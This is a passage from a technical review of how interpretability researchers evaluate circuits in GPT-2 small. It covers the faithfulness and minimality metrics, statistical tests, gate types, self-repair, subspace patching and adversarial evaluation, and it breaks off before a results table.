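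Geng and colleagues also made circuits by swapping random components in and out of published ones, and some of the ranking errors among these were larger. On the same four tasks, about 12 per cent of the misranked pairs had errors of at least 5 points, even with resample ablation.

They explain this by saying that the ablated surroundings change what the remaining components compute, so the score partly depends on how well a circuit works with the replacements. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the model's normal signals outside the circuits, which corrected the ranking in 96 cases. This figure is generous, because a case counted if any of up to 50 random selections worked on both the validation and the test prompts. The restored signals may also contain part of the answer. But in 60 cases restoring about 5 per cent of the eligible groups of connections was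 enough, which suggests that a few altered inputs can determine which circuit looks better.

### Whether stating the question is enough

One could reply that a sensitive score is still informative if the researcher says what it measures. The Tracr example supports this, since zero and resample ablation gave different results there and both results were right. Miller and colleagues accept much of this argument. They recommend testing a claim about edges with edge ablation, testing a claim about token positions by ablating at those positions, and reporting the whole procedure. Some of the other choices have better and worse options. For instance, a larger reference set gives a more accurate average.

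The reply is weaker when researchers use the score to choose between circuits. Geng and colleagues' resample results come from a single stated question, and choosing by score still gave the worse circuit in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs. These errors were typically small, so faithfulness can probably separate good circuits from bad ones, but a slightly higher score is little reason to prefer one good circuit to another.

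The 87 per cent figure for the IOI circuit means that these heads preserve most of the model's average preference for the right name over the wrong one when every connection among them is intact and the MLPs are running. It gives much less support to the particular connections that Wang and colleagues drew between the heads, because the tests that isolate those connections gave a median well over 100 per cent with mean ablation and about 50 per cent with causal scrubbing.

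## Completeness and minimality tested again

Later researchers found cases where Wang and colleagues' formulas for completeness and minimality give the wrong result, and ran new tests on the IOI circuit and several others.

### Circuits that pass or fail for the wrong reason

In a 2024 post from a research training programme, *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván built small counterexamples to the formulas. In one, a model adds the outputs of three nodes. Node A does the task perfectly by itself, and the other two always output −1 and +1, so they cancel. Zero-ablating only one of them makes the sum wrong, and the score F falls from 1 to 0.

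| Circuit | F | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, −1 and +1 (the whole model) | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A and −1 | 0 | No | No | Yes |

The whole model counts as minimal because ablating any single node lowers F to 0. But ablating −1 and +1 together changes nothing, so two of the three nodes are unnecessary. Niels and Iván suggest testing every group of nodes instead of each node alone, though even the IOI circuit has too many groups to test.

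The circuit of A and −1 fails the completeness test only because it is unfaithful. The completeness formula covers every set K of ablated nodes, including the empty set, and with nothing ablated it is the same as the faithfulness formula. Removing the −1 node makes this circuit complete, even though "incomplete" suggests that something is missing. The circuit also counts as minimal, because removing −1 changes F a lot and the formula doesn't account for whether the change is an improvement. Head L9H6 passed Wang and colleagues' minimality test for the same reason.

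The verdict also depends on how finely researchers divide the model into nodes. If they treat −1 and +1 as one node, ablating it has no effect, so the whole model is no longer minimal even though its computation has not changed.

This example relies on zero ablation. Mean or resample ablation would replace a constant output with the same constant, so neither node would seem to matter. Two components would cause the same problem in Wang and colleagues' mean-ablation test only if their outputs varied with the prompt and still cancelled each other out. The objection about single nodes and groups holds for any ablation.

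In another of their examples, a node B₁ does part of the task and inhibits a second node, B₂, which takes over if B₁ is ablated. The completeness formula requires a circuit to contain both. Niels and Iván call this a design decision with arguments on each side. A description of how the model usually does the task could omit B₂, since it contributes nothing in a normal run, but predicting what happens after an ablation requires including it.

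### Testing published circuits against random ones

Wang and colleagues' formulas also leave researchers to judge how small a gap has to be. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) replaced this judgement with statistical tests. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the researcher keeps unless the data would be very unlikely if it were true. Shi and colleagues set the chance of wrongly rejecting it at 5 per cent.

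| Test | Null hypothesis | A circuit passes if the data |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the whole model on between 40 and 60 per cent of prompts | Do not reject it |
| Independence | Once the circuit is ablated, the model's scores are unrelated to the intact model's scores | Do not reject it |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge of the circuit matters more than removing at least 90 per cent of irrelevant edges | Do not reject it for any edge |
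| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90 per cent of random circuits | Reject it |
| Partial necessity | Ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random circuit at most 90 per cent of the time | Reject it |

For the minimality test, Shi and colleagues needed examples of irrelevant edges, so they added to the circuit a random path from input to output, removed one of the new edges, and recorded how much the score changed. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit, to estimate how much removing an edge can change the score by chance. For sufficiency and partial necessity, they compared each published circuit with 100 random circuits, each built by adding random paths until it reached a chosen number of edges.

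They tested circuits from two compiled Tracr models, whose correct circuits are known, and four circuits from trained models. Two of the four, IOI and greater-than, are in GPT-2 small. The greater-than task is to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The other two, docstring and induction, are in small attention-only transformers. The docstring circuit predicts Python argument names, and the induction circuit completes repeated text, such as the second "Dursley" in "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs".

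| Circuit | Prompts on which it outscores the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled (both) | Identical scores | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring entry is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. Its main text says that the circuit passes the minimality test, while an appendix says that it fails and that fewer than half of its edges stand out from the irrelevant ones.

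The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model, but not by how much. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would therefore fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass, because the opposite errors again cancel.

The induction circuit's good results are weaker evidence than they look. Shi and colleagues describe all four circuits from trained models as manually discovered, but according to their appendix, the search algorithm ACDC found the induction circuit. ACDC removes edges that have little effect, so its circuits should do well on a test for unnecessary edges, especially if the test uses the same ablation. The circuit also passed the independence test, but that means only that the data did not reveal a connection. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often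 this test or the equivalence test misses a real difference.

All four circuits were much more faithful than random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits beat even random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges. This rules out chance, but the test is easier to pass than it seems. Suppose that 22 edges are all essential and that a random circuit includes each one independently with 90 per cent probability. It would contain all 22 only 0.9²² ≈ 10 per cent of the time, so even a rough circuit that had them all would usually be more faithful.

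Ablating any of the four circuits also did more damage than ablating random edges from the rest of the model. With resample ablation, however, ablating the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation. Resampling everything makes the model process the other prompt, whereas resampling only the circuit leaves a mixture of two prompts, which may push the answer further off. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from an ablation is not enough to judge a circuit.

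Shi and colleagues then removed edges from the circuits, starting with those that mattered least. They could remove about 20 per cent of the IOI circuit's edges and 50 per cent of the greater-than circuit's without reducing faithfulness. Some of the removable IOI edges may belong to backups. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they did not ablate other parts before measuring an edge's effect, so an edge that matters only when another is missing would look unnecessary.

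The two critiques are not fully independent. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of ACDC's developers, mentored Niels and Iván and co-wrote the paper by Shi and colleagues.

### Three ways for inputs to combine

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, trace incomplete circuits to the way in which components combine their inputs. They describe three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums them. To study the gates, they built a one-layer toy transformer in which two heads, A₁ and A₂, feed a third component. With x as the sum of the heads' outputs, the component computes

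AND: ReLU(x − 1)  OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x)  ADDER: ReLU(x)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Each head outputs 1, except that A₂ outputs 1.5 in the ADDER case.

| A₁ | A₂ | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Removed | Present | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Present | Removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Removed | Removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table shows the asymmetry that Heimersheim and Nanda described for single patches. Removing one head from an intact run (the top row) leaves the OR output at 1, and restoring one head in a corrupted run (the bottom row) leaves the AND output at 0. The ADDER output changes in both cases. Chen and colleagues worked out how this asymmetry affects automated searches.

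Most searches remove parts from an intact run, and their results on an OR gate with inputs A₁ and A₂ depend on the algorithm. If ACDC tests A₁ first, it finds no effect and removes A₁ permanently. Removing A₂ would then change the output from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps it. If it tests A₂ first, it keeps A₁ instead. EAP scores each edge with all the others in place and misses both. Methods that learn which edges to keep retain one of the two, because keeping both would make the circuit larger but no more faithful.

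Chen and colleagues therefore run each search in both directions. They label an edge AND if only the removal search finds it, OR if only the restoration search finds it, and ADDER if both do. The labels are reliable only if the two searches are equally strict. If one keeps many more edges than the other, some ADDER edges will be found by only one search and get the wrong label. Chen and colleagues deal with this by making the two circuits about the same size, a reasonable approximation that assumes circuits of similar size come from equally strict searches.

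On IOI, greater-than and a grammar task in GPT-2 small, ablating the combined circuits damaged the model more than ablating removal-only circuits with the same number of edges. Chen and colleagues count this as greater completeness, which Wang and colleagues measure differently. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. With the edge-learning method on IOI, for example, the removal-only circuits of 1,000 edges differed from one another by about 90 more edges, on average, than the combined ones did. Part of this may be because, for that method, Chen and colleagues produced the combined circuit by averaging the results of two separate searches.

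The gates Chen and colleagues found for IOI fit Wang and colleagues' classes of heads fairly well. OR gates mostly had inputs from a single class, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates usually joined different classes, such as a duplicate token head and a previous token head feeding an induction head. This supports the idea that heads in one class are partly interchangeable, although Chen and colleagues give examples rather than counts.

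Chen and colleagues' claim that any circuit can be represented with these three gates seems too strong. In the truth table, removing an input never raises the output. But in Niels and Iván's backup example, removing B₁ activates B₂, so describing it would also require something like a NOT gate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not clearly more faithful than existing ones and that their contribution is mainly theoretical.

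### How many edges the IOI task needs

Many papers treat a circuit as the smallest part of the model that is faithful on a task, and Hanna and colleagues define it this way. In practice, they aimed for circuits that contain 1 to 2 per cent of the model's edges and recover at least 85 per cent of its performance. Both the search method and the 85 per cent threshold affect the size of the resulting circuit.

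Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, introduced the edge-learning method that Chen and colleagues tested. Edge Pruning gives the edge from component j to component i a number z between 0 and 1, and passes on the mixture

z · yⱼ + (1 − z) · ỹⱼ

where yⱼ is component j's output in the current run and ỹⱼ is its output on a corrupted prompt. Training adjusts all these numbers together to keep the output close to the full model's while pushing as many as possible to 0. At the end, each edge is either kept or replaced. ACDC and EAP judge each edge separately, so neither takes full account of how edges work together.

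Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates. On 36,084 held-out prompts, its circuits had 2.65 times fewer edges than those from the next-best method, at the same faithfulness. Edge Pruning also exactly recovered the known circuits of two compiled models. The circuits from the earlier searches were therefore far from minimal on IOI, and Edge Pruning's own circuits give only an upper bound on the minimum size.

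A smaller circuit is not necessarily a better account of the model. If Chen and colleagues are right about OR gates, a method that rewards small size will drop all but one input to each gate. Some of the edges that Edge Pruning leaves out could then be backups that a complete circuit needs.

The effect of the faithfulness target is clearest in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, September 2026). Elimadi trained one copy of GPT-2 small further on a billion tokens of ordinary text. A second copy received the same text plus adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to make the model's predictions worse. Elimadi then ranked all 32,491 edges with EAP-IG and kept the top k, for 16 values of k. Faithfulness was 0 per cent for a fully corrupted run and 100 per cent for the whole model. The table gives the smallest k tested that reached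 each target on IOI.

| Model | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Adversarially trained | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model's circuit contains about 3 per cent of the edges at a faithfulness target of 85 per cent, and about half of them at 95 per cent. Between 1,000 and 8,000 edges, faithfulness rose only from 87 to 91 per cent, which suggests that many of the added edges contribute very little. The target also affects which model has the smaller circuit. The standard model does at 70 per cent, the two tie at 85, and the adversarially trained model needs an eighth as many edges at 95.

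The edge counts are approximate. Elimadi tested circuits of 8,000 and 16,000 edges but none in between, so the standard model could have crossed 95 per cent anywhere in that range. Faithfulness did not always rise with circuit size. The adversarially trained model reached 97 per cent with 2,000 edges but fell to 92 per cent with 4,000. The corrupted prompts swapped the two names, so an omitted edge could carry evidence for the wrong answer, which may have increased the number of edges needed. Elimadi notes that these are the smallest circuits one algorithm found, not the smallest possible, and Edge Pruning's results suggest that another method could find smaller ones. When Elimadi repeated the training on a different collection of text, the standard model needed 8,000 edges to reach 95 per cent and the adversarially trained model needed 2,000.

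### Whether there is one minimal circuit

For a fixed model, set of prompts, ablation, measure and faithfulness target, there is a smallest number of edges that meets the target, because the model has finitely many subsets of edges. GPT-2 small has 2³²⁴⁹¹ such subsets, too many to check. Passing a minimality test does not show that a circuit is the smallest possible. In the model with the −1 and +1 nodes, a circuit of three nodes passes Wang and colleagues' test, although one node would be enough.

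Even if researchers knew the minimum circuit size, more than one circuit could have it. A circuit can keep either input of a two-input OR gate, so ten such gates would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally small and faithful circuits. "The minimal circuit" is therefore not well defined in general, although "a circuit of minimal size for this target" is.

Including every input to every gate would remove the choice in Chen and colleagues' idealised model, but make the circuit larger. In a trained model, thousands of edges can each have a small effect, as in Elimadi's results, and the researcher still has to decide which are too small to count. A graph of faithfulness against circuit size avoids that decision and gives more information than any single circuit.

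## What single attention heads and directions do in the circuit

Wang and colleagues assigned roles to heads in the IOI circuit mostly from how those heads behave on one kind of sentence. Several later studies kept those heads in the circuit but revised their roles. Arthur Conmy co-wrote both the original paper and two of the later studies, so those two are not fully independent of it.

### Why one head lowers the right answer

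On IOI prompts, the negative name mover L10H7 lowers the score of "Mary", and Wang and colleagues guessed that this hedges against wrong predictions. McDougall and colleagues examined the same head on ordinary web text and described its main role in three steps. Their example is "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, in this case "love".
2. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love".
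3. L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The same steps occur on the Mary sentence. The name movers copy "Mary", and L10H7 then attends to "Mary" and lowers its score. The head seems to hurt performance only because the copied word is the right answer on this task.

The head's weights support the second and third steps. When L10H7 attends to a single token, that token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most for 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues also calculated which token the head would attend to most if the model were predicting a given token and the head could attend to any token in the vocabulary. For 95.7 per cent of tokens, it was the predicted token. The match was much weaker when they replaced the prediction with a token that was merely present, so L10H7 does more than attend to repeated tokens.

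To measure how much of the head this explains, they ablated everything else it does. They kept its output only for the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and for each of these they kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit. The share explained is

1 − D(partly ablated) / D(fully ablated)

where D is the average divergence of the model's output probabilities from their normal values. The result was 76.9 per cent. Restricting only where the head attends gave 95.2 per cent, and restricting only what it writes gave 81.1 per cent, so most of the unexplained part lies in what it writes.

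These figures cover the head's direct effect on the output, which accounts for most of its effect on the model's loss. The partial ablation also keeps the head's actual attention weights for the chosen tokens, so it does not show that the three steps predict how strongly L10H7 will suppress a word, which McDougall and colleagues say they cannot explain.

The original guess about hedging is compatible with copy suppression. L10H7 spreads the model's probabilities more widely and reduces overconfidence, while most other heads do the opposite. Hedging could be why training produced the head, and copy suppression could be how it works. McDougall and colleagues treat this as one of three untested theories. Another is that the head corrects earlier heads that copy too readily. But hedging seems too general as a description of the head, because L10H7 mainly lowers predictions that repeat something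 in the text, not all confident predictions.

### Self-repair and the Hydra effect

Copy suppression also explains part of self-repair, and so part of why ablating the three name movers did so little damage. When those heads no longer copy "Mary", L10H7 has less to suppress, and its weaker suppression offsets some of the lost support for "Mary".

McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation (x) and after it (y). Head c's share of the repair is

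(y_c − x_c) / Σ(y_i − x_i)

The two negative name movers together accounted for 39 per cent. The backup name movers respond in the opposite way, attending less to a name while the name movers copy it and more once the copying stops. It is unclear what they detect. When the researchers removed the "Mary" direction from the signal that the name movers send them, most backup heads behaved much as before.

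*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. The study compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The direct effect is how much the layer's output raises the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score falls when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

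In most layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. After an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect.

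They trained the model without dropout, and it still showed self-repair. They say this disproves Wang and colleagues' suggestion that dropout causes self-repair, but dropout could still have contributed to it in GPT-2 small.

McGrath and colleagues also distinguish erasure from repair. Suppose a component adds 3 to the right answer's score. A later component that acts as an eraser subtracts 3 in the normal run and nothing after the first component is ablated, while a backup adds nothing in the normal run and 3 after the ablation. In both cases the ablation leaves the output unchanged and the later component's contribution rises by 3, but only the backup replaces what was lost.

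### Varying the strength of an ablation

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the strength of an ablation to test whether a later component switches on after damage or responds gradually to whatever it receives. A single ablation cannot distinguish the two because it gives only two points of comparison. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of statements, one true and one false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carry just over half of the preference for the correct verdict.

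Let a(x) be such a neuron's activation on one statement, a(x′) its activation on the paired statement, m the average of the two, and Δ = a(x′) − a(x). They set the activation to

a(λ) = m − λΔ/2

The dose λ is 1 in the normal run, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the paired statement's value. As an invented example, suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Then m = 4, Δ = −4 and a(λ) = 4 + 2λ. Zero ablation gives λ = −2, which is further towards "false" than the false statement itself. Mean ablation could give λ = 0 for this pair and other values for other pairs. Part of what researchers call repair may therefore be a response to the opposite signal that their ablation inserted.

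At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component r contributed to the correct verdict. They found that a straight line describes most of the results:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

A component that switches on only after damage should give a flat line followed by a jump. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, meaning the component pushes harder against the verdict as the signal for it grows. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights. The lines they fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9 per cent of the component's range, though they acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well. They chose components whose weights affect words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ among other components.

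They then tested the published IOI heads. Their intervention could reach ten of them, and seven of those followed the straight line, all with negative slopes. They conclude that the backup reported in 2022 was the release of an opposition already present in the normal model.

This is evidence against an emergency switch in those seven heads, but they could still act as backups. An eraser and a backup can both follow the law with the same slope and differ only in the intercept. With γ = −2, a component with own = 0 contributes −2 in the normal run and 0 at the midpoint, so it is an eraser. A component with own = 2 contributes 0 in the normal run and 2 at the midpoint, so it acts as a backup. The seven negative slopes therefore don't determine how much of the repair on IOI is erasure, and three heads did not fit the law at all.

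Ahmad and colleagues present their law as a single explanation for self-repair. They contrast it with *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), in which Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have one mechanism. Rushing and Nanda attributed part of it to layer normalisation, which can enlarge the remaining contributions when an ablation shrinks the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues found that this accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation in their checks. But Ahmad and colleagues' evidence for a single mechanism comes mainly from one task, and McDougall and colleagues had found that negative and backup heads respond in opposite ways, which a single straight line can describe even if the mechanisms differ.

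### What the position signal records

Wang and colleagues had shown that the S-inhibition heads mostly send the name movers information about which position in the sentence to avoid, but they had not shown how the model represents that position. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) investigated this in layers 5 and 6, which contain the induction heads that supply this information.

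A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. It approximates an activation z as

z ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction, and each f is its strength, which is zero for most features on any one input. The aim is to find directions with a recognisable meaning. For layer 5 of GPT-2 small, about 20 features were active at a time, and Kissane and colleagues judged 80 per cent of a sample of 30 to be interpretable.

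Ablating the layer-5 features one at a time on IOI prompts noticeably reduced the logit difference for three of them. All three respond to a repeated name according to whether it first appeared before or after "and" in a phrase like "Mary and John". This suggests that the signal encodes the name's order relative to "and", not its distance or absolute position.

Kissane and colleagues also tested this without the autoencoder in two experiments. In both, they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from an altered prompt. The first altered prompt changed the names and added text at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93 per cent of its logit difference, on a scale where zero ablation of the same outputs gives 0. The second only changed "and" to "alongside",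 and the model retained 43 per cent.

This is good evidence that "and" matters more than distance. But 43 per cent of the signal survived without "and", so the claim that "and" alone determines the signal seems too strong. "Alongside" may partly have the same effect, or the model may use a second cue. The experiments measured the signal where it enters the S-inhibition heads, so those heads could still transform it before passing it on.

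The autoencoder results may also explain why the circuit includes L5H5 but not L5H1, although both are induction heads in layer 5. L5H5 responds strongly to a single repeated token, while L5H1 mostly responds when at least two tokens in a row repeat. Only "John" repeats in the Mary sentence, so L5H1 would have little to respond to.

A role in one circuit may cover only a small part of what a head does. Kissane and colleagues examined the ten features most associated with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and found that all ten were closely related in only 14 heads. L10H2, a backup name mover in the IOI circuit, also helps copy digits and complete web addresses. On prompts built for each task, ablating it did more damage than ablating any other head in layer 10.

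### How a patch can use a dormant direction

Researchers can also patch a single direction within an activation to locate a feature such as the position signal. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the answer as intended even if the model does not normally use that direction.

Their argument needs only two numbers, p and q. Suppose that p differs between prompts but no later component reads it, while q is always 0 in normal runs but would add 2q to the output if it changed. Prompt A produces the activation (1, 0) and prompt B produces (−1, 0). Both contribute 0 to the output. Patching from A into B along a direction v of length 1 gives

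h′ = h_B + [(h_A − h_B) · v] v

Patching along p changes only a number that nothing reads. Patching along q changes nothing, because q is 0 on both prompts. Now take the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the activations is (2, 0), and its product with v is √2, so

h′ = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The contribution to the output rises from 0 to 2. The patch adds half of the difference along p to q, giving q a value that it has in neither prompt. Copying the whole activation from A would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged. Makelov and colleagues call p "disconnected" and q "dormant".

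An MLP in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden numbers and compresses them into 768 before adding them to the residual stream, so a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions in its hidden activation cannot affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues tested the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. The original study had found this MLP unimportant. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by gradient descent so that patching it changes the output as if the two names had swapped places. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference on prompts with new names and templates. A reduction above 100 per cent means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

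| What they patched | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Direction found by DAS | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part of that direction that later components read | 14% | 128% |

For the residual stream, the last row counts only what the three name movers read. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its unread part, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the right answer. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is their strongest evidence, because a random MLP cannot have learned anything about names.

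### The reply and what remains in dispute

Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, gave Makelov and colleagues feedback on their paper. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later components ignore, so even a correct direction may well include a part that those components ignore.

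Wu and colleagues use a small network from the original paper as their example. It turns an input x into the hidden numbers (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The third number clearly carries the signal. Patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives the correct output, 5. But removing the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this gives only 1.8, so the test would reject the right direction.

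That result depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula requires a length of 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. After rescaling, the patch gives 5, its full effect. Rescaling therefore makes the apparent illusion smaller, although Wu and colleagues say it would make it larger. Even so, the test cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network, because the diagonal of the first two numbers, which Makelov and colleagues call illusory, also gives 5. The network's output depends on only one combination of the hidden numbers, so the readable parts of all directions differ only in length. A real MLP has 768 outputs, so the readable parts of two directions can differ in more than length.

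Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The patch along the MLP direction made the model prefer the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they consider a null result. They add that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can be trivial if the difference was tiny to begin with. On IOI, however, the difference averages about 3.5, so a 47 per cent fall would cut the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that shifts the odds this far matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

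Wu and colleagues are more persuasive about a second experiment, on recalling facts, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that only forces one answer would pass this test, so passing is weak evidence of what DAS finds when researchers train it on many examples and test it on new ones.

Wu and colleagues' own IOI experiments agree with the original data. Intervening on a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 changed the answer as intended about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent for a direction in the layer-8 MLP. They also found that no single head in layer 8 could change the answer, and that the S-inhibition heads L8H6 and L8H10 together did so less than 20 per cent of the time. They infer that many heads share the position signal. But counting only changed answers misses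 heads that shift the odds without changing the answer, so it could exaggerate how widely the signal is spread.

Neither group thinks the layer-8 MLP contributes much to this task, so they disagree mainly about what a successful patch means when it involves a dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two real position signals that normally cancel out, with the patch changing only one. They think this unlikely because, by their argument, such a direction should exist in almost any MLP between two communicating components. Wu and colleagues would count such a direction as real but latent causal structure. Their view is reasonable if the question is which direction can control the answer. But for the model to use a direction on ordinary prompts, the part that later components read has to vary on those prompts, and in the layer-8 MLP it barely does.

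## Whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes

A faithfulness score is an average over many prompts, so it can be high even if the circuit fails to match the model on some of them. GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to the giver's name than to the recipient's on fewer than 1 in 100 IOI prompts. A program that always chose the recipient would therefore agree with the model more than 99 per cent of the time without reproducing any of its mistakes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also warns that aggregate faithfulness can hide failures on individual inputs.

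### Searching for the worst inputs

For the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which circuit and model differ most. They measured the difference by KL divergence:

KL = Σ M(t) ln( M(t) / C(t) )

M(t) and C(t) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and large when the circuit gives a very low probability to a token that the model gives a high probability. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9. If the circuit gives "Mary" 0.5, the divergence is 0.37, and if it gives "Mary" 0.1, the divergence is 1.76.

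They used resample ablation on a million pairs of normal and corrupted prompts. In their main test, the corrupted prompt could mention a different object and place, because Wang and colleagues' explanation gives no role to either. But this can also insert information that suits the corrupted prompt instead of the normal one. In eight of the ten worst IOI pairs, the circuit's top answer was "them", which is a sensible ending for a corrupted prompt in which a third person gives a drink to the first two.

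The fairer test paired prompts the way the original datasets did, so the two prompts in each IOI pair differed only in their names. The table gives the divergences measured in that test.

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

The IOI circuit failed on ordinary sentences. In one, Alicia and Steven have fun at a hospital, and Steven gives a kiss to someone. The model's top answer was "Alicia", but the circuit's was "Steven", which had a logit more than 5 points above the circuit's next choice. In all ten of the worst matched pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, the circuit's top answer was the giver instead of the recipient, which was the model's top answer.

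They suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the gift is romantic. Eight of the ten pairs involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, and their breakdown by object also shows especially poor results for kisses and necklaces. But all ten pairs use the same sentence template, so the wording may matter as much as the gift.

The docstring circuit often repeated an argument that the documentation had already covered. This is less surprising because Heimersheim and Janiak had warned in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* that the circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance. The greater-than circuit performed well, and its top answer was a valid later year even in its ten worst cases.

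The largest divergence depends on how many pairs the researchers try, so a high percentile is a more stable measure. To estimate the sample size needed, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso take n random pairs and use the value at rank ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, counting from the smallest, as an upper bound for the p-th percentile. The bound fails only if at least that many sampled values lie below the true percentile, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that. For example, with 1,282 pairs and ε = 0.01, the 52nd-largest divergence is at or above the true 95th percentile with 95 per cent probability.

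Testing a circuit on sampled inputs cannot rule out other inputs where it differs more from the model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method of searching for circuits whose output provably stays within a set distance of the model's for every input near chosen examples.

A disagreement between circuit and model on a single input is also weak evidence against the circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit can match the model at one input while computing a very different function. Adding edges can also worsen the match at one input while making the circuit as a whole more like the model. Disagreements are stronger evidence when they form a pattern across many prompts.

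### Scoring right and wrong answers separately

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, published in September, found such a pattern in the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. They took the model's choice to be whichever of the two names has the higher logit, and did the same for each circuit. They then calculated two rates of agreement:

A_ok = P( circuit's choice = model's choice, given that the model is right )

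A_err = P( circuit's choice = model's choice, given that the model is wrong )

The model made 884 errors on 100,000 test prompts. The table gives the results under mean ablation, with agreement in per cent. The column for close calls covers right answers that the model gave by about as small a margin as its wrong ones.

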